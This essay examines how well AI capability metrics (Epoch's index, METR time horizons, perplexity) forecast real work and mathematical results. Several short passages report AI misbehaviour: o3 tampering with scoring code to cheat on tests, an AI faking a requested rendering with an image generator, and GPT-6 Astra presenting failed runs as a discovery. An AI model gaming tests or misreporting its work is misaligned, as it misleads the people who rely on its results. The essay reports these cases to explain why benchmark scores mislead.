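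Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. In their sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

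The accuracy of technology forecasts varies a good deal by source. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found that predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 were quite accurate. *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of coming breakthroughs did poorly, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which recommends watching for technologies that are already improving fast. Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to every question generally did badly, even when the idea was correct. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because some judges are more generous than others in deciding whether a vague prediction came true.

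None of this evidence directly measures how often a milestone arrives when a metric reaches its threshold. The cost studies test whether a metric keeps to its trend, not what followed. The studies of dated forecasts check whether the predicted events happened, but they seldom isolate forecasts based on a metric and a threshold. DNA sequencing, for example, is one of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies. Its cost fell by more than half in an average year, so it is a success by their standard. But that standard doesn't test whether cheap sequencing brings cheap medicines, which some drug companies expected from the same trend.

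## Testing the AI capability trends

Farmer and Lafond could follow the price of solar modules for decades, but most AI benchmarks saturate within a few years, and weak models all score close to zero on the harder ones. Extending a trend line over many years requires a measure with a wider range. The two most common are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon.

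### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds the index with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. Chess sites do something similar when they rate both players and puzzles. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. A one-unit gain in capability therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 7 near the top.

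Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. For example, it can compare an old model with a new one if a mid-level model was scored on an easy benchmark with the old one and on a hard benchmark with the new one.

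The capability scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On the published index, GPT-5 scores about 150. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one that scores 100, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C.

A single number also hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

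### How METR measures time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each AI, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^a)

Here t is the human time for the task, a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. This is the same S-curve as in the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the AI works. The AI may finish such a task in minutes, or fail.

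An 80% success rate requires (t ÷ h)^a to equal ¼. If a is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an AI that completes half of the tasks that take people 12 hours would complete 80% of those that take 3 hours and 99% of those that take about 7 minutes.

If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape as models improve, the horizons for all success rates grow at the same rate, and a stricter standard only delays the date. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches 12 hours eight months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it more than two years after the 50% horizon. A forecast of when AI will "do a day's work" therefore needs to include how often the AI may fail.

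### Current values and earlier extrapolations

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It estimates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. For the next model up, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate a horizon of at least 16 hours because it had too few longer tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's older task set as mostly saturated for 50% horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 60 hours by December 2026, but that task set can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

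The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A year earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch's estimate that leading models gain 16.6 points a year. Adding that to Gemini's score gives 171, slightly below the actual result. The gap means little, since Gemini's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 152 to 158.

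Recent extrapolations have tended to be too low. METR's 2025 paper reported a long trend with a doubling time of seven months and a possible faster one of about four months that began in 2024. Starting from Sonnet 3.7's horizon of an hour and a half, the slower trend predicts about five hours a year later and the faster one predicts 12, which is what Opus 4.6 reached. The Rosetta Stone paper's trend for the index, converted into hours, was also too low. It implied a horizon of about eight hours half a year after GPT-5.

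The more recent trend predicted better in that case, but a trend can be too recent, because a slope drawn through two points mostly reflects how unusual the second one is. If the jump to Mythos Preview marked a new doubling time of one month, AI would complete tasks that take an expert more than five years by the end of 2026, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which treats this as unlikely. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, soon gave a reason to doubt it. According to a comment on the article, Anthropic's best models had gained 13.6 points a year on the company's internal version of the index, and Opus 4.7 landed only about one point above that line.

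### What drives the curves

Processor clock speeds rose until two of their three causes ran out, so a forecaster should ask what pushes the AI curves up. The Rosetta Stone paper separates computing power from everything else:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in FLOP), k is the return on extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168.

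The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. About 0.3 of that came from b, meaning that each year developers needed only about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach a given capability. The other 0.25 would require training runs to grow about 4.5-fold a year. If that growth slowed to a doubling each year, the formula gives 0.41 units a year, about three-quarters of the old pace. If training runs stopped growing, it gives 0.3.

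These shares are rough. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, and the plausible annual saving in computing ranges from nothing to 50-fold. The two causes also interact. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers also need computing power to test new ideas, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if computing power stopped growing.

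**Computing power and spending.** The amount of computing in a training run depends on how much a company spends and how much computing each dollar buys. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, training runs can grow 4.5-fold a year only if spending on them triples annually. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $27 billion in three years and $59 trillion in ten, about half of the world's yearly output. Growth therefore has to slow within a decade, and probably much sooner. Anthropic names chip production, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible limits, but gives no figures for them.

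**Algorithms.** Recent evidence suggests that the best models depend less on huge training runs than outsiders thought. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of overall progress to algorithms.

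Chip designers in 2001 knew roughly how short a pipeline stage could get, but there is no comparable floor for the computing a given capability requires, so we can't calculate when this cause will run out. It could also speed up, since AI now does some of the research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly because of AI itself.

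So far the feedback may be modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress as a whole speeds up by only 15 to 20%, because engineering is one input among several. Outsiders have little evidence to check such estimates against. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence to write *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

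**Training on tasks with checkable answers.** Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. Reinforcement learning works especially well when a computer can check the answer, as with many maths problems and code that comes with tests.

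Faisal reports that OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in pretraining performance. That is more than a year's progress at the usual rate, and almost all of it came from later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet rose in the same way, from 130 to 133 to 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. The capability curve kept rising in the meantime because reinforcement learning drove the gains instead.

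Part of that gain can happen only once. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. The next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Shorter pipeline stages gave clock speeds the same kind of temporary boost.

Companies also need good training tasks. Anthropic has thousands of sets of tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Tasks with no quick way to check the answer are harder to train on, and benchmarks contain few of them.

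AI capability has several causes, and one has already taken over from another without a visible dip in the trend. That makes a sudden stop less likely than it was for clock speeds. Extrapolating the trend is still much better justified for two or three years than for ten, because at least one major cause, the growth of spending, can't continue at its recent pace for a decade.

### What a unit of capability means

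The scale may also account for some of a curve's shape. Suppose four AI models, released six months apart, take two tests of the same skill.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, mostly ordinary questions | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| B, mostly hard questions | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |

Both tests rank the models identically, but progress is steady on A and accelerating on B, and the scores alone can't show which trend is right. The forecasts also differ. At an average gain of 20 points per release, the next model would reach 100 on A, but reaching 100 on B would take almost two more releases.

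The two main measures of AI differ in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, while time horizons keep doubling. Yet the index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures rank models in largely the same order. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends on which measure we treat as the natural scale.

METR's estimates put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at just under 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6 at 12. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which would be odd. The time a person needs for a task may instead grow exponentially with its difficulty. For example, a mathematics student can solve in an hour an exam problem that would take a beginner months of study. If difficulty works this way, each doubling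 of the horizon may be a fairly constant step in ability.

A different weakness of the index is that it assumes a particular shape for the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. Its formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73% on that benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well but imply different gaps in capability between the models.

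This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports that the best index score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. It notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But researchers also introduced many new tests of maths, coding and reasoning in this period. If the new tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the old ones did, progress can appear to speed up even if its rate hasn't changed.

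METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. The shortest ones are single actions, while most of the rest require many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If an AI's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task that needs ten correct steps rises from 35% to 60%. Scores can therefore start climbing faster when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if the success rate per step keeps improving at the same pace. The two accelerations may share this cause, in which case they don't confirm each other.

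In the Rosetta Stone paper's own simulations, its method for detecting accelerations gave a false positive in 38% of the runs that had no acceleration. On the real data, the method found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the twofold change it was meant to detect. Reasoning models changed how AI works, so a real acceleration is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Judging a scale by what it predicts

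A scale can be useful without measuring capability itself. Chess ratings made it possible to predict fairly well when a machine would beat Kasparov, even though nobody had decided how much cleverer a 200-point lead makes a player.

Time horizons have the advantage of a real unit with a true zero, so 12 hours is twice as long as six. Employers pay for work by the hour, so task length matters to them whether or not "twice as long" means "twice as capable". A forecaster can predict when AI will complete half of all month-long software tasks of the kind METR uses, and METR could in principle check the prediction.

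The case for the index rests on how well it predicts results not used to build it. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted a formula that converts index scores into time horizons, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested. On the remaining models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their horizons. Of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the typical one explained 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Combining many benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most of them miss individually.

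This answers much of the objection about units, but mainly for predictions about other tests. Time horizons, like most benchmarks, are based on tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, so the two measures could agree closely and still leave out the same abilities.

The objection most weakens statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" or "progress has doubled in speed". It is less of a problem for a forecast that a model will pass a named test by a given date, provided that the trend on the chosen scale has matched later data. A forecaster can also run the extrapolation on two scales. If the resulting dates are years apart, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of scale.

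### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue in public about which measure to use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model gives each possible next fragment a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

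loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The typical probability the models assigned to the correct fragment of text therefore rose from 37% to 47%.

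Perplexity has real units and doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. It captures gains from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI than computing power alone, because much of the recent speed-up comes from using computing power more efficiently.

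But better prediction doesn't directly measure ability, and the step from 37% to 47% gives no reason to expect that a chatbot would turn into a system that solves open problems. The same blog post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. Someone who extends the loss curve may predict the future loss correctly and still not know what loss a given capability requires.

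Besides tracking progress, Pachocki wanted each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

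The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI models, with the figures that Faisal gives from Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

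Companies could also easily evade a limit based on loss. According to 凤凰网's summary of Kaplan's second point, a company can change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to every word that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Goodhart's law usually describes people pushing a score up, but a limit would give companies a reason to make their score worse.

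Kaplan's third worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point trend for the best such models. A limit on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the new speed could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the old one. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading companies' models. It could also change once a limit applied, since companies would then have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

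Comparisons between companies are harder still. Each measures loss on its own private code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even OpenAI's own models are hard to compare, because OpenAI changed how they divide text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of text for the test. Ivanov found that using code, web pages or other text made little difference for downloadable models, which eases one part of that concern.

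Kaplan would track loss, capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For forecasting, loss is most useful as a check on pretraining, which is one cause of progress. A falling loss is good evidence that pretraining is still improving. Later training can still raise capability when loss is flat, so a flat loss doesn't show that AI has stalled.

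## Comparing AI benchmark scores with real work and research

The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts time horizons well, but both measures come mostly from tests that a computer can mark, and clients and employers apply a different standard. Researchers checked BLEU by asking whether people preferred the translations with higher scores, and since 2025 several groups have run the same kind of comparison on AI systems. In paid work, AI systems scored highly well before they produced work that people would accept. In mathematics, they solved famous open problems within months of mastering the hardest tests.

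### How a score can mislead

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without an agreed definition of it. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Such tests matter because a model that scores 75 on a 100-question benchmark can beat one that scores 70 by luck alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that of eight benchmarks it had checked, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

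Test questions can also leak into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding test, tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs in public software projects. The fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76% on projects in the benchmark and 53% on projects outside it, which suggests that part of the score comes from memorization.

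In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that fixed every bug correctly but didn't match what those tests required would score about 84%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Fable 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The last ten points or so may come mainly from remembering or guessing the expected fix.

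The choice of tasks can change which model looks best. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The same choice arises on a larger scale in benchmarks of economic value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to picking fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the leading models, but a high score would be weak evidence about work in the omitted industries.

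Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a program or another AI instead. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, measures how inaccurate such a grader can be. The Center and Scale Labs run the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. For each project, people compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center built an AI judge to make the same decision and adjusted its strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched people's. It then tested the judge on two newer models.

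| Model | Human acceptance rate | AI judge's acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. But it showed a sixfold improvement from the older models to Opus 4.8, while human graders found a 2.5-fold improvement. Like the metrics that replaced BLEU, the judge had a good record on older systems but was less reliable on new ones.

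This work is hard to grade partly because grading it requires the same skills as doing it. One client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and faked the picture with an image generator. A judge can catch this only by opening the model in the right software and looking at it, which AI systems still do unreliably.

Agents also cheat on automatically scored tests. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. On a larger and more varied set, the rate was under 1%. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could read the scoring code in the first set. A benchmark average can therefore include successes achieved by cheating, and their share depends on how the test is built.

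### Code that works and code that people accept

Automated tests check whether a program does what it should, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable and fits in with the rest. For a study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. Their judgments were somewhat inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After allowing for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

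The newest of those models dated from late 2025, and they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't mean that half of AI code is useless. But a forecaster who needs code that people will accept should expect to wait longer than the test scores suggest.

Some newer benchmarks include the stricter standard. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, requires a model to solve difficult problems while meeting the standards of a commercial codebase. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on its hardest section, more than double the 13.4% of Opus 4.8, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. FrontierCode's problems are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the stricter standard for code quality explains only part of the gap between 29.3% and the 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

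In early 2025 METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI now sped developers up. Developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. The slowdown of early 2025 has therefore very likely become a speedup, but the size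 of the speedup is hard to measure because few developers will work without AI for an experiment. In a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled his speed at building benchmarks, but he acknowledged METR's evidence that people estimate this badly.

### Documents and freelance projects

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the best model's output at least as good as the expert's in just under half the tasks. According to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, GDPval was close to saturated within about half a year. Around that time, the best AI system completed only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

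The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. In GDPval, the AI receives the instructions and all the documents it needs, and usually returns a single document. Florian Brand, who reviewed GDPval with Burnham, compares this to fixing a bug or adding a small feature in software. Once AI could do such tasks, it changed how programmers spend their day but didn't replace them. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected higher scores on GDPval and similar benchmarks to go with greater usefulness, but thought that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks were too self-contained.

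The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work that is closer to a whole job. Its projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and often require several kinds of file. In October 2025, the best AI system completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. By July 2026, Fable 5 had completed 15.8%, or 38 of 240.

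With so many projects, the rise can't be luck, but better models are only part of the cause. The newer systems could operate ordinary desktop programs, and a second AI reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50.

A forecast based on this rise depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the rate kept growing sixfold every eight months, AI would complete every project by March 2027. An S-curve through the same two points would reach 50% in early 2027 but 90% only in the autumn. Two points are too few to choose between the curves. Some projects may also need skills that are improving much more slowly than the average.

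The projects also give a direct test of time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the median project in the index took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If the horizon applied to freelance work, Opus 4.6 should have completed about half the projects, but it completed only 4.2%.

The Remote Labor Index results also don't fit METR's assumption that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with task length. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Success rates this low make any pattern harder to see, so one may appear as models improve. For now, "AI can do 12-hour tasks" is a reasonable summary for METR's software tasks, but it is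 misleading for remote work in general.

Some of the missing skills are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer, and takes about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested the newest models on its own employees' work. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his regular tasks, and it failed them all. Epoch then built a larger test of 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context and use the right tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

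*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

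One failure shows why 65% may be further from success than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. The main conclusion of such a report would be wrong even if most of the work were sound.

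An average score can also rise for a long time before an AI's work on any task is good enough to use. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and an AI meets each with a probability of 65%. It will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 90% per requirement, it will do so about once in three. Employers might therefore see little usable work for years and then quickly see a great deal, even if the AI's skill improves steadily.

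The test is small and covers one unusual workplace. Its design also hides some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the best models will always fail most of what remains, so a forecaster should count the removed tasks too.

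### FrontierMath and the open problems

A program can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems, including those in Tier 4, the hardest tier. But the milestone that interests mathematicians is proving things that nobody has yet proved.

| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Results on open problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | about 5% | – |
| June 2026 | 88% | – |
| By 1 August 2026 | – | OpenAI solves ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade |
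| September 2026 | 97.6% | – |
| October 2026 | – | OpenAI publishes results on 372 problems |
| November 2026 | – | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude |

The June score comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, and the September score, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from Latent Space. Epoch revised the problem set during this period, so the first score isn't strictly comparable with the others, but no plausible revision could explain a rise this large.

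The benchmark did indicate what was coming. When Epoch AI launched a companion benchmark made entirely of unsolved problems, it wrote in *FrontierMath* that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. That forecast was right, but it gave no date, and nobody had worked out which Tier 4 score would mean that AI could prove famous conjectures. A forecaster who waited for a score near 100% would have been slightly late, since OpenAI had solved the ten problems with an internal version of Astra before releasing the model.

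The achievement is hard to measure because a company can publish its successes without its failures. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many others it had tried at that price. OpenAI disclosed more in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the 372 results, a rate of 9%. It completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. An AI that scores 97.6% on Tier 4 therefore still fails on most open problems, though human mathematicians had solved none of them.

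A count that starts from a list of open problems avoids this difficulty. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

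The list depends on what mathematicians had written about, so nobody could fill it with problems that suited AI. But it favours famous problems, which AI companies have the most reason to attempt, so the share may be lower among obscure ones. A different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), gives some reassurance. It has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of those 500 problems.

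Lists of this kind still need careful upkeep. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the maintainers of a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of those changes only recorded solutions that people had found years earlier.

Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching through enough cases, appear to be a minority of AI results. They make up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder finds that they make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

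Whether AI has new ideas is harder to decide. Epoch AI's earlier notes on its benchmark, *About FrontierMath*, said that even the best AI results up to then had applied known techniques. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes Roman Sauer's comment on the October results. He found his favourite trick in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems. Sauer had thought of mathematicians as people who apply a few tricks skilfully, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

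The rate of discovery can't simply be extrapolated. At the pace of the past six months, the problems still open among the top 100 would all be solved within about a year, and they are probably harder on average than those solved first. Tao (2026) compares good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent endless questions, but mathematicians can learn from only a few of them, and AI is solving the good ones faster than people replace them.

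### Why mathematics and paid work differ

A mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of OpenAI's October results. Errors are also found quickly. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Reliable checking helps in training, and it also lets a company run 4,000 attempts and discard the failures, so that a 9% success rate produces hundreds of results.

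A client who hires an AI for a freelance project has no such filter. At a success rate of 15.8%, someone must inspect about six pieces of work to find an acceptable one, which may take a professional hours. The same success rate is therefore much more useful in a field where checking is quick and reliable.

Real work also requires context that a model may lack. A mathematical problem usually fits on a page, and anyone with the right training can understand it from published work. An employee at Epoch learns from colleagues and past examples what makes a good chart or a useful experiment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic cluttered with too much information. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment.

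A task's length seems to matter less than people often assume. In Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark, an AI has to rebuild a program from its documentation. It can run the original but can't see its code. AI systems have rebuilt a text converter of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. They can keep going for so long because they can compare their version with the original to see what remains to be done. Long projects are harder when the goal is vague or the client discovers only at the end that something is wrong.

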